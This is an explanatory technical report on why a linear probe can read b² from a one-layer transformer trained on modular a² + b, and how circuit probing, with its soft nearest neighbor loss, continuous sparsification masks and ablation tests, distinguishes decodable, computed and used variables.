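# Linear probing and circuit probing: when a probe reads a variable the network does not use

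## What does a linear probe measure, and when does a network use a variable?

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict a variable from a neural network's internal activity. They often take high accuracy as evidence that the network represents that variable. In *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) trained a small network to compute a² + b from a and b. A linear probe then predicted b² from the network's internal activity with 100% accuracy, even though the task doesn't require b².

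Either the network does unnecessary work, or the probe succeeds for some other reason. To tell which, we need to look more closely at the network, the probe, and what "represents" means.

### The task and the network

The arithmetic is modular, so the answer is the remainder when a² + b is divided by 113. If a = 20 and b = 50, the sum is 450, and subtracting 339 (3 × 113) leaves 111. Because 113 is prime, two different numbers between 0 and 112 have the same square modulo 113 exactly when they add up to 113. For example, 20 and 93 both square to 61. The 113 possible values of b therefore give only 57 values of b², one from zero and 56 from the pairs formed by the other 112 numbers.

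The network is a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, with a single layer. Its input is a sequence of three symbols, called tokens: a, b, and a fixed third token P. The network has to produce its answer at P's position. Each token has an embedding, a learned list of 128 numbers. Nothing in the input indicates that 21 comes after 20, so the network has to learn any arithmetic it needs during training. Lepori and colleagues trained it on a third of the 12,769 possible pairs, after which it answered nearly all of the others correctly.

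Interpretability researchers describe the computation in terms of a residual stream. This is a running vector at each token position, which begins as the token's embedding and to which every block of the network adds its output. A one-layer transformer has two blocks. The attention block comes first and moves information between positions, which is how anything about a and b reaches the position of P. The MLP block (for multilayer perceptron, an ordinary small neural network) then works on each position separately. Leaving out normalisation and the encoding of position, the vector at P goes through these steps:

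h₀ = embedding of P

h₁ = h₀ + output of the attention block

h₂ = h₁ + output of the MLP block, given h₁

A last linear map turns h₂ into one score for each possible answer.

The obvious algorithm for the task squares a and then adds b. Its causal graph has an arrow from a to a², and arrows from a² and b to the answer. Here a² is an intermediate variable, meaning a quantity that an algorithm computes on the way from input to output, and b² does not appear. Other algorithms can give the same answers. For the related task a² − b², Lepori and colleagues point out that a network could square both numbers and subtract, or could multiply a + b by a − b. Even for a² + b, an algorithm could add b² early on and subtract it at the end. Correct answers alone therefore cannot show which algorithm a network uses, so researchers examine its internals with a probe.

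### The probe

Take an activation vector h from somewhere in the network, for instance h₁ above. A linear probe for a variable with a fixed set of possible values is the function

p = softmax(Wh + β)

where W is a matrix with one row for each possible value and β holds one offset for each value. (The offset usually goes by the letter b, which is already taken.) Multiplying W by h and adding β gives every value k a score z_k. The softmax turns the scores into probabilities, p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j), and the value with the highest probability is the probe's guess. For a quantity on a continuous scale one drops the softmax, and the probe becomes a linear regression. Either way each entry of h enters the score with a fixed weight. The probe cannot multiply two entries together, or check whether one of them passes a threshold, before it adds them up. A nonlinear probe can, because it puts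 a small neural network where the linear map was; the one that Lepori and colleagues used has 256 hidden units.

To train the probe, a researcher runs the trained network on many inputs, records h for each, and labels each h with the true value of the variable. Training keeps the network's weights frozen and adjusts only W and β to lower the average of −log p for the correct value (the cross-entropy loss). The researcher then scores the probe on inputs that were not used to train it.

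A probe's accuracy is hard to interpret without a baseline. In *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, Belinkov (2021) asks whether a score of 87.8 would be high or low. The lowest baseline is chance, the accuracy of guessing without looking at h. With 113 equally likely values, chance is 1 in 113, or just under 1%, which is the figure Lepori and colleagues give for their probes. For squares this is slightly too low, because always guessing the same nonzero square is right 2 times in 113. The difference matters more when one answer is much more common than the others. If nine sentences in ten have a singular subject, always answering "singular" scores 90%, so a probe that scores 91% has found almost nothing.

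For b², guessing is right about 2% of the time and the probe is right 100% of the time, so luck does not explain the probe's accuracy. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, notes that a probe's expected loss is an upper bound on the uncertainty about the variable that remains once h is known. A low loss therefore guarantees that h carries at least a certain amount of information about the variable. When b is drawn evenly from 0 to 112, the uncertainty about b² is about 5.8 bits before h is known, and a probe that never errs shows that h carries all of that information.

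The token b carries the same 5.8 bits before the network has done anything with it, so the presence of information shows little by itself. A linear probe also requires the information to be in a particular format. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard biological example. The signals that leave the retina contain the identity of the object in view, but a linear readout cannot extract it until later stages of the visual system have transformed those signals. A linear probe therefore measures whether a variable can be recovered from h by a weighted sum. A high score establishes that it can, at least for inputs like those in the test set. A low score is harder to interpret, because the variable may be present in another format.

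### What researchers have inferred from success

Probing began because neural networks are opaque. Older translation systems had explicit components for syntax, but a neural translation system has only vectors, and by the mid-2010s researchers wanted to know which grammatical properties those vectors encoded. Training a classifier on the vectors was an easy way to test this. Belinkov traces the method from word embeddings in 2015 through sentence embeddings and translation models, along with parallel work in computer vision, and summarizes what the early papers concluded when a classifier scored well. Some took a good score as a sign of the quality of the vectors, others as a sign that the information was readable or extractable, and they seldom defined these terms.

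A few went further and took a probe's success as a clue to how the network does its job. They saw the linear probe's simplicity as a safeguard, because a complex probe might construct features that the network never uses, while a linear one can only pick up features that are already encoded linearly. That is roughly true of linear probes, but the network may still not use the features they find. Belinkov traces the problem to the procedure. Researchers train the network on one task and then train the probe on another, without using the network's output. The probe's accuracy therefore can't show whether that output depends on what the probe found.

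That criticism is now widely accepted. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, lists "the model uses P" among the claims that probing cannot support, and recommends probes mainly as a source of hypotheses for causal tests. It also notes that activations can hold information left over from earlier processing that no later step reads.

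### Decodable, computed, used

A linear probe can decode a variable that the network does not use. Suppose a small network receives a digit from 0 to 9 and must output whether the digit is at least 5. Its hidden layer has ten units, one for each digit, and the output unit adds up units 5 to 9. A linear probe on the hidden layer can tell perfectly whether the digit is odd by adding up units 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, although no part of the network sorts digits into odd and even.

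We now add an eleventh unit that switches on for odd digits and has no outgoing connection. The network computes oddness, since one of its parts produces one output for all odd digits and another for all even ones. But its answers still do not depend on this unit, so setting the unit to any value leaves them unchanged.

Finally, suppose the answer should be "yes" only if the digit is odd and at least 5, and the output unit responds when the oddness unit and a second unit, for size, are both on. This network uses oddness, because forcing the oddness unit off has the effect it should have under the algorithm. If the input is 7, the answer changes from "yes" to "no", as it would be for an 8. If the input is 3, the answer stays "no", because 3 is less than 5.

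The same distinctions apply to a² + b. A variable is *decodable* if a probe can predict it from the activations. It is *computed* if some part of the network produces outputs that fall into groups according to its value, the criterion Lepori and colleagues use. A part that computes a² must put its outputs for 20 and 93 in the same group, because both square to 61 modulo 113, and its output for 21 in a different group. A part that only passes on the token's identity will produce distinct outputs for 20 and 93.

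A network *uses* a variable if changing the variable's value inside the network changes the output in the way that an algorithm containing the variable predicts. With a = 20 and b = 50, the correct answer is 111. If we replace the internal value of a², which is 61, with 9, the square of 3, a network that uses a² should answer 59. The output must match this prediction because an intervention that turns 111 into 17 may only have broken something.

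A linear probe can decode a variable that the network does not compute, and even a variable the network computes may go unused. A network might also depend on a variable in a format that no linear probe can read, so a probe's failure does not show that the variable is unused. Researchers can find evidence that neural activity is used before they know what it encodes. Baker and colleagues cite research on frogs that found the neural activity behind prey detection, though its format and precise content are still debated.

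### The dispute over "represent"

Researchers use the verb "represent" for more than one of these claims. Lepori and colleagues write that b² is not represented at any point in training, and fault linear probes for implying that it is. For them, a variable is represented only if some part of the network computes it, so decodability is not enough. *Represented Is Not Computed* (Darade and Thorat, 2026) uses the word more broadly. It reports that transformers trained to extract digits of a number written in another base had linearly decodable intermediate quantities from the textbook formula. It calls those quantities represented, even though the causal route it traced to the answer does not carry them. Its "computed" is close to "used" in the sense above. By its standard, the network trained on a² + b does represent b². The two papers would therefore describe the same result in opposite words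 without necessarily disagreeing about any fact.

Baker and colleagues find the same range of usages across whole disciplines, and concede that no single concept of representation may suit even everyone in their own group. They arrange the usages in three levels. At the first, a state represents whatever it carries information about, so a heart rate represents excitement. At the second, the information must also be useful for the system's goals, in a usable format, or both. Their typical example of research at this level is linear decoding, which they say cannot show actual use. At the third, the state must make a causal difference downstream. The variable b² fits the second level awkwardly, because its format is usable but it is useless for the task. They give a similar example of a rat in a maze, whose brain may hold easily decodable detail about the texture of the walls that has no bearing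 on where the food is.

They do not rank the third level above the others, and there is a fair case for the looser senses. An engineer building a brain–computer interface, for example, only needs intended movement to be "represented" in the sense that it can be decoded from a signal, whether or not that signal drives any muscle.

Explaining what a network does requires more than showing that a probe can read a variable from its activations. Harding starts from such explanations. Suppose a language model wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that it treated "waltzes" as a verb. The suggestion makes sense only if the model has an internal state that represents part of speech and affects the classification. Harding therefore sets out three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property: the activations carry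 information about the property, the system uses that information to perform its task, and an activation can misrepresent the property. Harding intends the criteria as a basis for a theory of representation and leaves the details to rival accounts.

A successful probe meets the first criterion but does not test the second, use. For that, Harding proposes a counterfactual test, which involves reducing the information that the activation carries about the property, leaving everything else in the activation unchanged, and checking whether performance gets worse. Reducing the information is difficult because nobody knows in advance how the later layers decode the property, so the intervention has to make every plausible probe for it fail. Leaving everything else unchanged is difficult because the same vector carries other properties, which the intervention may damage. This is a particular concern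 for b², because it is a function of b, which the network needs.

Philosophers do not all accept the full list. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes an older tradition that bases representation on information alone, the kind of information smoke carries about fire, and adds that on such a view nothing special prevents language models from representing the world. *Representation in large language models* (2025) keeps Harding's information condition nearly unchanged and has similar conditions on use, but drops the requirement that error be possible. Causal tests by Lepori and colleagues found no role for b² in the network's answers. If those tests are sound, the network represents b² only if information suffices without use.

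The verb "represent" does not distinguish between a variable that is decodable, one that is computed and one that is used. The rest of this report therefore uses those three terms, in the senses given above, and keeps "represent" only where an author's own claim depends on it.

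## Why can a linear probe read b² from a network that computes a² + b?

Lepori and colleagues trained a one-layer version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, to compute a² + b. The network's attention block has four heads. Each head assigns a weight to every input position, applies a linear map to the vector at that position, and takes the weighted sum of the results. The four sums together form the block's output at P.

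The network showed grokking, meaning that it fitted its training pairs long before it could answer new ones. Accuracy on new pairs rose slowly for about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data), then climbed quickly to nearly 100% by epoch 17,500. A linear probe on the vector at P read a² with 100% accuracy very early in training, long before the network could answer new pairs reliably. At the end of training, linear and nonlinear probes both read a² and b² with 100% accuracy.

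Probes on the attention block's output alone gave similar results to probes on the full vector. After the MLP, the scores for a² became erratic, so this section focuses on h₁, the vector at P between the attention block and the MLP. Lepori and colleagues briefly explain that both a² and b² are linearly decodable from the token's identity. Squaring is not a linear operation, so their explanation needs more detail to show how a linear probe can recover a square.

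### How b gets to the last token

The MLP works only on the vector at P, so h₁ must already contain the information that determines the answer. But if the attention block did the whole calculation, h₁ might hold only the sum a² + b, which does not determine b. For example, a sum of 111 could come from a = 20 and b = 50 or from a = 0 and b = 111.

A linear probe recovers a² from h₁ without error, and the rest of the network computes a² + b from the same h₁. Subtracting a² from a² + b gives b, so h₁ determines b on every pair that the network answers correctly. It therefore also determines every function of b, including b².

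Other networks also carry input tokens to the position where they answer. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) examined a model that does its intermediate reasoning in hidden vectors instead of written text. On a polynomial task modulo 50, a linear probe could still read the last input at the answer token with a confidence of about 0.85, where guessing would give 0.02. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) probed TabPFN, a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data, on the task a·b + c. Probes on the answer token recovered the inputs with a very high R² (the share of a variable's variance that the probe explains) from the fifth layer until the last, where R² dropped.

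A token's identity can become harder for a linear probe to read as the token passes through more layers. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) found that linear probes easily recover a token's identity from the hidden state at its own position in the earliest layers, and do worst around the middle of the network. The a² + b network has only one layer, so it has little opportunity to re-encode its inputs in this way.

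Whether a linear probe can extract b² from h₁ depends on how h₁ represents b. If one entry of h₁ held b as an ordinary number and the rest held nothing about it, a linear probe could give each label only one unbroken stretch of the number line. The numbers 20 and 93 have the same square modulo 113, but the 72 numbers between them have other squares and need other labels. Such a probe would be right for at most 58 of the 113 values. The network instead gives each number its own embedding of 128 entries, so a linear probe has many more values to combine.

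### A lookup table inside a linear map

Suppose the 113 embeddings, before the attention block mixes them, are linearly independent, meaning none is a weighted sum of the others. Then for any labelling of the numbers, some linear map sends every embedding to its label.

To prove this, put the embeddings e₀, …, e₁₁₂ side by side as the columns of a matrix E with 128 rows. Independence means that Ex = 0 only when x = 0. The square matrix EᵀE then has an inverse, because EᵀEx = 0 implies |Ex|² = xᵀEᵀEx = 0, and so x = 0. We can therefore define

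R = (EᵀE)⁻¹Eᵀ

and RE is the identity matrix. Applied to the embedding of b, R gives a list of 113 entries with a 1 in the place for b and a 0 everywhere else. Now write the labelling as a table Y, with one row for each label, one column for each number, and a 1 wherever the number has that label. The map

W = YR

sends the embedding of b to column b of the table. The right label scores 1 and every other label scores 0. Multiplying W by a large constant brings the softmax probability of the right label as close to 1 as we like.

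R identifies the number and Y looks up its label. Their product is a single matrix, so the procedure is a linear probe. The argument doesn't depend on squaring, so the same construction can also read whether b is odd, or even a randomly assigned label. This is why researchers use random labels as a control on probes.

The embeddings don't need training to be linearly independent either. If their entries start out as random numbers, 113 vectors in 128 dimensions are linearly independent with probability 1, so a linear probe could read a² from the embedding of a before the first step of training. The early success at P is therefore much less surprising, because the attention block only has to pass along the embedding of a in a form that differs from the embedding of b.

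### Two tokens in one vector

The proof concerns one embedding at a time, and the vector at P combines two. If we leave out normalisation and treat each head's weights as fixed, h₁ has the form

h₁ = c + Ae_a + Be_b

where c is the same for every input, and the matrices A and B collect what the four heads do to the vectors at the first and second positions. A and B have to differ, since otherwise swapping a and b would leave h₁ unchanged, and a² + b is not the same as b² + a.

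There are 113 possible contributions from a, the vectors Ae_a, and another 113 from b. These 226 vectors share 128 dimensions, so they cannot all be independent. A score that depends on b alone must stay the same when a changes, so it must be zero on every difference between two of the vectors Ae_a. If those 113 vectors are independent, their differences fill 112 dimensions. That leaves 16 dimensions in which b appears without interference from a, but an arbitrary lookup table for b needs 112.

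The lookup proof therefore doesn't guarantee that the probe will succeed at P. The probe can still succeed there, because the score for the right label only has to be the highest and may otherwise vary with a. It can also succeed much more easily if the network stores each number in a few dimensions. If the contributions of a vary within 12 dimensions and those of b within another 12, both fit into 128, and a linear map can remove the contributions of a and keep those of b.

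Experiments on other networks show that linear probes can separate tokens that share a vector. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) studied recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and compress it into a final vector. It trained a separate linear probe to recover the number at each of six positions. The probes were nearly perfect on plain recurrent networks and less accurate at some positions on two more elaborate types. The paper also built probes directly from a description of the vector as a sum of terms, each combining a token with its position. The formula for h₁ above is the same kind of sum, with two tokens.

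### Sines and cosines

A transformer trained on a closely related task does store numbers compactly. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) analyzed a one-layer network that adds a and b modulo 113. It has the same width, number of heads and MLP size as the a² + b network, and it was trained on 30% of the pairs. They applied a Fourier transform to its embeddings, which splits them into waves of different frequencies. Only six frequencies had sizeable strength, and the later parts of the network made significant use of five of them.

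The embedding of a number n in that network consists mainly of the values

cos(2πkn/113) and sin(2πkn/113)

for a few whole numbers k. Each pair of values places n on a circle, and adding two numbers modulo 113 amounts to adding their angles. Two of the four heads approximately compute products of these waves, and the other two mostly strengthen the embeddings in the residual stream.

Six frequencies, each with a sine and a cosine, take up 12 dimensions. In a network like this, the 113 embeddings lie almost entirely within those 12 dimensions, so any linear independence among them depends on their tiny components outside those dimensions. The lookup proof is therefore of little practical help here. It explains the probe's success well near the start of training, but a finished network may need another explanation.

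Such an explanation exists if the a² + b network stores b in the way Nanda and colleagues found for addition. This explanation is a derivation that neither paper reports. Lepori and colleagues do not analyse their embeddings in terms of waves, but their network also has to add b to something modulo 113, so a similar code for b is plausible.

The derivation depends on the symmetry of the cosine, which is the same for an angle and its negative. Modulo a prime p, the negative of b is p − b, so

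cos(2πkb/p) = cos(2πk(p − b)/p)

for every whole number k. As long as k is not a multiple of p, no other number gives the same cosine. And b and p − b are exactly the numbers that share a square. A cosine coordinate therefore groups the values of b by b², although nothing in the network has squared b.

The case p = 7 is small enough to work through with k = 1.

| b | b² mod 7 | cos(2πb/7) | score of this square when b = 5 |
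|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −0.72 |
| 1 or 6 | 1 | 0.623 | −0.33 |
| 2 or 5 | 4 | −0.223 | 0.02 |
| 3 or 4 | 2 | −0.901 | −0.21 |

The four squares sit at four separate points on a line. To read them off, a probe can choose the square whose point m lies nearest to the observed cosine x. That looks like a nonlinear rule, since it compares the squared distances (x − m)² = x² − 2mx + m². But x² is the same for all four squares, so it makes no difference to which one wins. Dropping it and rescaling leaves the score

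z = mx − m²/2

which is a fixed weight times x plus a fixed offset, exactly what a linear probe computes. For b = 5 the cosine is −0.223. The square 4 then gets the highest score, as the last column shows, and 5² = 25 does leave 4 after division by 7.

With p = 113, the same rule has to separate 57 points on a line. A single frequency is enough in principle, but the closest points are only 0.0015 apart, so a little noise would make the rule mix them up. Using several frequencies removes most of this difficulty. At the five frequencies that Nanda and colleagues found in use (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), the cosines for b = 0 are all 1, while for b = 1 they are 0.71, −0.37, −0.65, −0.69 and −0.97. The nearest-point rule is still linear with five coordinates.

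The network needs the sines as well as the cosines to distinguish b from −b. The cosines are identical for 20 and 93, but a² + 20 and a² + 93 are different answers. A probe for b² can give the sines a weight of zero, because the cosines identify b up to sign, which is enough to determine b². The grouping by square therefore comes from the coordinates the probe selects, while the full code for b still distinguishes 20 from 93.

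If the embeddings are independent, as in a lookup table, every labelling of b should be as easy to read as b², whereas if they are built from cosines, b² should be easy and many other labellings hard. In the example with p = 7, the numbers 0 to 6 lie in order around a circle, and a linear probe with two labels can only cut the circle into two arcs. It cannot separate odd from even numbers, because they alternate. Twelve dimensions allow more complicated divisions of 113 numbers, but still only a tiny fraction of the possible ones.

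Squares might also enter through the embeddings. GPT-2 has one embedding table for all positions, so the number 50 has the same embedding whether it appears as a or as b. The network has to compute the square of a number when it appears as a. Training could therefore build waves in both n and n² into the embedding of n, and the attention block might pass both on when n is b. This is also conjecture, and circuit probing's score of 54.9% on b² is evidence against waves in b² reaching the attention block's output.

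### What held-out pairs can test

A test on new inputs doesn't expose a lookup table for b² because of how Lepori and colleagues divided the data. According to their appendix, they drew the training third from all possible pairs (a, b). Each value of b occurs in 113 pairs, so about 38 of them fall into the training set. If the selection is random, the chance that even one value of b is missing from the training set is less than 1 in 10¹⁷.

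Suppose the pair (20, 50) is in the test set. The probe was not trained on this pair, but it was trained on dozens of other pairs with b = 50, all labelled 50² = 14 modulo 113. A table that maps each of the 113 values of b to b² is enough to label every test pair correctly. Success on the test therefore rules out a probe that has only memorised individual pairs, and shows that the probe can still read b when a changes. It does not show whether the probe found anything in the activations that relates b to its square.

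Holding out values of b would be a harder test. A researcher could train the probe on inputs with b from 0 to 56 and test it on inputs with b from 57 to 112. Every nonzero square has two roots, one in each range, so every label would occur in the probe's training data, but none of the test values of b would. The network would still have to train on all 113 values, because its tokens have no built-in order.

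A pure lookup table would fail this test. It has no entry for 93, so its accuracy should fall to around chance. A probe that relies on the cosines would pass, because 93 has the same cosines as 20. High accuracy would therefore show that some directions in the activations group b with −b, but not that the network uses b², since the wave code produces this grouping as a by-product of storing b.

Low accuracy would be harder to interpret, because a probe can miss the cosines even when they are there. Suppose p = 7 and a probe trains on b = 0, 1, 2 and 3, then labels each new number by its nearest training point, using both the sine and the cosine. The number 5 should get the same label as 2. But on the circle, 5 is three steps from 2 and only two from 0 and from 3, so the probe gets it wrong. Its training data did not show that the sine was irrelevant. A researcher could reduce this risk by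 penalising large weights or testing the cosine directions separately. Lepori and colleagues' code is public on GitHub, so these variants should be fairly easy to try.

### Functions of one token and functions of two

All of these explanations turn on b² being a function of a single input token. A probe for a function of two tokens, such as a + b, has a harder job. If h₁ is a sum of one contribution from a and another from b, then every score that a linear probe can compute has the form

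z_s(a, b) = f_s(a) + g_s(b)

where s is the label, and the offset is part of either term. For a label that depends only on b, the probe can make f_s zero and put the whole table into g_s. For a + b modulo p, no choice of f_s and g_s gets every pair right.

The right label cannot win for every pair. If it did, the score of the label a + b would always be higher than the score of the label a + b + 1, with both labels taken modulo p, so its sum over all pairs would also be higher. But the two sums are equal. For a fixed a, as b runs through its p values, a + b and a + b + 1 each run through every label exactly once, so the terms f_s(a) have the same total in both sums. The same reasoning with b fixed shows that the terms g_s(b) do too.

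The result rules out only a perfect score. If the network placed a and b on an ordinary number line and added their positions, a linear probe could still get a + b modulo 113 right for 75% of pairs. Two ordinary sums produce each label, and the probe would match the label to one of them and misclassify pairs with the other sum. However, Lepori and colleagues' linear probe scored 0% on a + b in the network for a² − b².

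A real attention block can depart from this simple sum because its weights may depend on a and b. Nanda and colleagues found such weights in the addition network, where two heads approximately compute products of waves. An MLP can also combine tokens. Functions of two tokens can therefore become linearly readable, but only after some nonlinear part of the network combines the tokens. A perfect score on such a function is more informative than a perfect score on b² because it shows that the network has combined the tokens, though it doesn't show whether later parts use the result.

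The argument is weaker for ordinary numbers than for modular ones, because a product of ordinary numbers is often correlated with its factors. In the TabPFN experiment, the researchers also probed the answer token for the product a·b, which the task requires. If a and b are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the best weighted sum of a and b explains 6/7 of the variance in a·b. A probe could therefore reach an R² of about 0.86 for the product even if the network had copied both inputs and never multiplied them.

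## How does circuit probing work?

Circuit probing searches the network's existing weights for a subset, called a circuit, that computes the variable. Unlike a linear probe, it adds no new weights. If a block contains such a circuit, deleting the rest of the block should leave outputs that group by the variable's value.

The researcher first chooses a variable and a block. Lepori and colleagues search one attention or MLP block at a time, and for the a² + b network they examine the vector that the block adds to the residual stream at P. They freeze every weight in the network and attach a mask to the block's neurons. A neuron here is one column of a weight matrix, containing the weights that compute one entry of a linear map's output. The mask multiplies each column by 1, which leaves it unchanged, or by 0, which stops it from passing on anything about the input.

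GPT-2's attention block contains two linear maps. The first produces the queries, keys and values, which determine how much weight each head gives to each position and what it copies from there. The second combines the heads' results. With vectors of 128 entries, the first map has 384 columns and the second has 128, so a mask for the block is a list of 512 zeros and ones. There are about 10¹⁵⁴ possible masks, too many to try them all. Circuit probing therefore uses gradient descent, which requires a loss that measures grouping and a way to change the mask gradually.

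### A loss that rewards grouping

The loss comes from work on image classifiers. Frosst, Papernot and Hinton (2019), in *Analyzing and Improving Representations with the Soft Nearest Neighbor Loss*, took a loss that Salakhutdinov and Hinton had proposed in 2007 and added a temperature T. For a batch of n vectors x with labels y, it is

L = −(1/n) Σᵢ log(Nᵢ / Dᵢ)

Nᵢ = the sum of exp(−|xᵢ − xⱼ|²/T) over all other vectors j with the same label as i

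Dᵢ = the sum of exp(−|xᵢ − xₖ|²/T) over all other vectors k

The fraction Nᵢ/Dᵢ is the probability that a randomly picked neighbour of xᵢ has the same label as xᵢ, where nearby vectors are more likely to be picked than distant ones. At a low temperature, all but the closest vectors have almost no chance of being picked.

Suppose a block has two output neurons and produces these outputs for four values of b:

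| b | b² mod 113 | neuron 1 | neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 61 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 93 | 61 | 0.5 | −1 |
| 2 | 4 | −0.5 | 1 |
| 111 | 4 | −0.5 | −1 |

Neuron 1 separates the two squares, and neuron 2 separates the two numbers that share a square. The output for 20 is at squared distance 4 from the output for 93, 1 from the output for 2, and 5 from the output for 111. With T = 1, N = e⁻⁴ = 0.018 and D = e⁻⁴ + e⁻¹ + e⁻⁵ = 0.393. The chance of picking 93 is 4.7%, and its negative log is about 3.07. The other three outputs give the same figure by symmetry, so the loss is 3.07.

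Deleting neuron 2 moves the outputs for 20 and 93 to the same point, at a squared distance of 1 from the other two outputs. The chance of picking a matching neighbour rises to 1/(1 + 2e⁻¹), or 58%, and the loss falls to 0.55. Deleting neuron 1 instead raises the loss to 4.04. Deleting both makes all four outputs coincide, so a random neighbour matches one time in three and the loss is log 3, or 1.10. The best mask therefore keeps neuron 1 and deletes neuron 2.

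The formula in Lepori and colleagues' appendix differs from the one above. It uses cosine distance, which depends only on the direction of the outputs, and it has no temperature, no logarithm and no minus sign in front of the distance. Without the minus sign, the formula would give distant vectors more weight, and training would push outputs with the same label apart, the opposite of what the accompanying text describes. The formula works if "cosine distance" means cosine similarity, which is high for vectors that point the same way. The missing logarithm matters less, because both versions are lowest when every neighbour has the right label. The public code should show which version they ran.

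Frosst and colleagues show that the loss can be low even when outputs with the same label form several widely separated clusters, as long as each cluster contains only that label. Lepori and colleagues train the mask on batches of 500 inputs, so a typical batch contains each value of b about four times, with different values of a. If the block only passes on the identity of b, the outputs for b = 20 can form one tight cluster and the outputs for b = 93 another, even though both have the same b² label. Each output's nearest neighbours then share its label, so at a low temperature the loss is almost as low as it would be if the two clusters were merged. A low loss is therefore not enough to show that a circuit computes b², and the method needs a separate test.

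### From a gradual mask to a binary one

A large circuit is likely to include neurons that have nothing to do with the variable, so training also penalises size. It minimises

L + λ Σₙ mₙ

where mₙ is the mask's entry for neuron n and λ is the price of keeping one neuron. When every entry is 0 or 1, the sum is simply the number of neurons that the mask keeps. Researchers call this an L0 penalty.

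Gradient descent moves in small steps, and there is no small step from 0 to 1. Continuous sparsification, which Savarese, Silva and Maire (2019) introduced in *Winning the Lottery with Continuous Sparsification*, replaces each entry of the mask with

m = σ(βs) = 1/(1 + exp(−βs))

Training adjusts s, while β follows a fixed schedule. When β is small, the curve is smooth and a neuron can be partly on. As β grows, the curve approaches a step, with m = 0 for negative s and m = 1 for positive s.

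Lepori and colleagues start every s at 0, so all neurons begin half on, and raise β exponentially to 200 over 90 epochs. For a neuron with s = 0.05, the mask entry is 0.51 at β = 1, 0.67 halfway through the schedule, when β is about 14, and 0.99995 at β = 200. For a neuron with s = −0.05, the entry falls to 0.00005. After training, an exact step replaces the sigmoid, so every neuron is either fully on or off. Savarese and colleagues designed the technique to shrink networks and trained the weights and the mask together, whereas circuit probing trains only the mask.

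For the one-layer networks, λ is one in a million. If the sum runs over 512 neurons, the penalty is at most about 0.0005. Such a small penalty does little to prevent the mask from keeping a neuron that helps with the grouping, but it favours deleting a neuron that makes no difference. When no set of neurons groups the outputs by the variable, the best mask may delete everything. In the example above, an empty mask has a lower loss than a mask that keeps only neuron 2.

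### Testing the circuit

The first test uses a 1-nearest-neighbour classifier. For each label, the researcher picks one training input at random and records the circuit's output. For b² this gives 57 reference vectors. Each held-out input then receives the label of the reference vector closest to its own output. Lepori and colleagues point out that this is equivalent to a linear classifier whose weights are the sampled vectors. Unlike a linear probe, however, the test can't learn to ignore directions such as the sines of b, because its distances depend on every direction that the mask has left in place.

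Using only one vector per label makes the test demanding. The numbers 2 and 111 both square to 4 modulo 113. (The appendix by Lepori and colleagues misprints the pair as 4 and 111, but 4² is 16.) Suppose the reference vector for the label 4 comes from an input with b = 2. If the circuit computes b², its output for b = 111 will be close to that vector, and the classifier will label it correctly. If the circuit only passes on the identity of the input token, there is no reason to expect the output for 111 to be closer to the vector for 2 than to any other.

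This gives a baseline for a block that passes on the identity of b and does nothing more. The 113 values of b form 57 classes, and the reference set includes one value from each. The classifier labels those 57 values correctly and has to guess on the other 56, so its accuracy is about

57/113 = 50.4%

Lucky guesses would add just under one percentage point. Without any information about b, the classifier would be right less than 2% of the time. A circuit probing score of 50% on b² is therefore far above random guessing, but we should expect the same score from a block that never squares b. This *identity baseline* depends on the variable. If each class contained four numbers instead of two, passing on the token's identity would give a score of only about 25%.

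The second test is ablation, which means removing the circuit and measuring the change in behaviour. The researcher inverts the mask, so that the full network runs with the rest of the block but without the circuit. If the network uses a² and only this circuit computes it, the answers should go wrong. This reasoning depends on the circuit doing nothing else. Lepori and colleagues think this is unlikely to be completely true, because single neurons often take part in several computations. They rely on the size penalty to limit the problem.

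Ablation also falls short of the strict test for use. Lepori and colleagues can remove the circuit for a², but they can't make it output the square of a different number, because they don't know how several circuits within a block combine to produce the block's single output vector.

### What a mask cannot do

In the example with four vectors, neuron 1 happened to separate the squares by itself. If we rotate the four points by 45 degrees, each neuron carries an equal mixture of the two original ones. The distances between the points stay the same, so the loss with both neurons is still 3.07. But keeping either neuron alone now gives a loss of 2.01, and the best mask is the empty one, with a loss of 1.10. A linear probe can still recover the original neuron 1 by adding the two neurons with equal weights.

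The same could happen with the wave code that may explain the linear probe's success on b². If each neuron carries a mixture of sines and cosines, a linear probe can cancel the sines, but a mask can't remove them without also losing cosines. A mask can only keep or remove what each neuron carries, not rotate the activations or give one neuron twice the weight of another.

A mask can still do some things that a linear probe can't, because it acts inside the block. Deleting entries of the queries and keys changes how much weight each head gives to each position, and no linear map applied to the block's finished output could reproduce every such change. The mask's search is narrower because it has only 512 on-or-off settings, while a linear probe with 113 labels has 14,577 adjustable numbers, including the offsets.

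These limits make a failed search hard to interpret. The network may still compute the variable, but in directions that don't line up with neurons, or across two blocks when the search covers only one. Lepori and colleagues say that circuit probing can provide evidence that a network performs a computation, but can't yet show definitively that it doesn't.

### The earlier subnetwork probe

Circuit probing adapts a method from Cao, Sanh and Rush's *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks* (2021). They worried that a small neural network used as a probe might learn the task from its labels instead of finding anything in the model. They therefore trained a mask over the weights of BERT, a language model from Google, and fed the masked model's output to a classification head. Their mask covers the whole encoder, which is all the layers above the word embeddings, and is trained together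 with the head. Circuit probing masks only one block and has no head, so the block's outputs must themselves cluster by label.

The two methods also make their masks binary in different ways. Cao and colleagues sample each mask entry during training from a distribution that puts some of its probability on exactly 0 and exactly 1. Savarese and colleagues argue against such sampling because the network's output can change sharply from one pass to the next and the final mask behaves differently from the ones in training. NeuroSurgeon, a software toolkit by Lepori and colleagues, includes both methods, and *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) still uses the earlier one.

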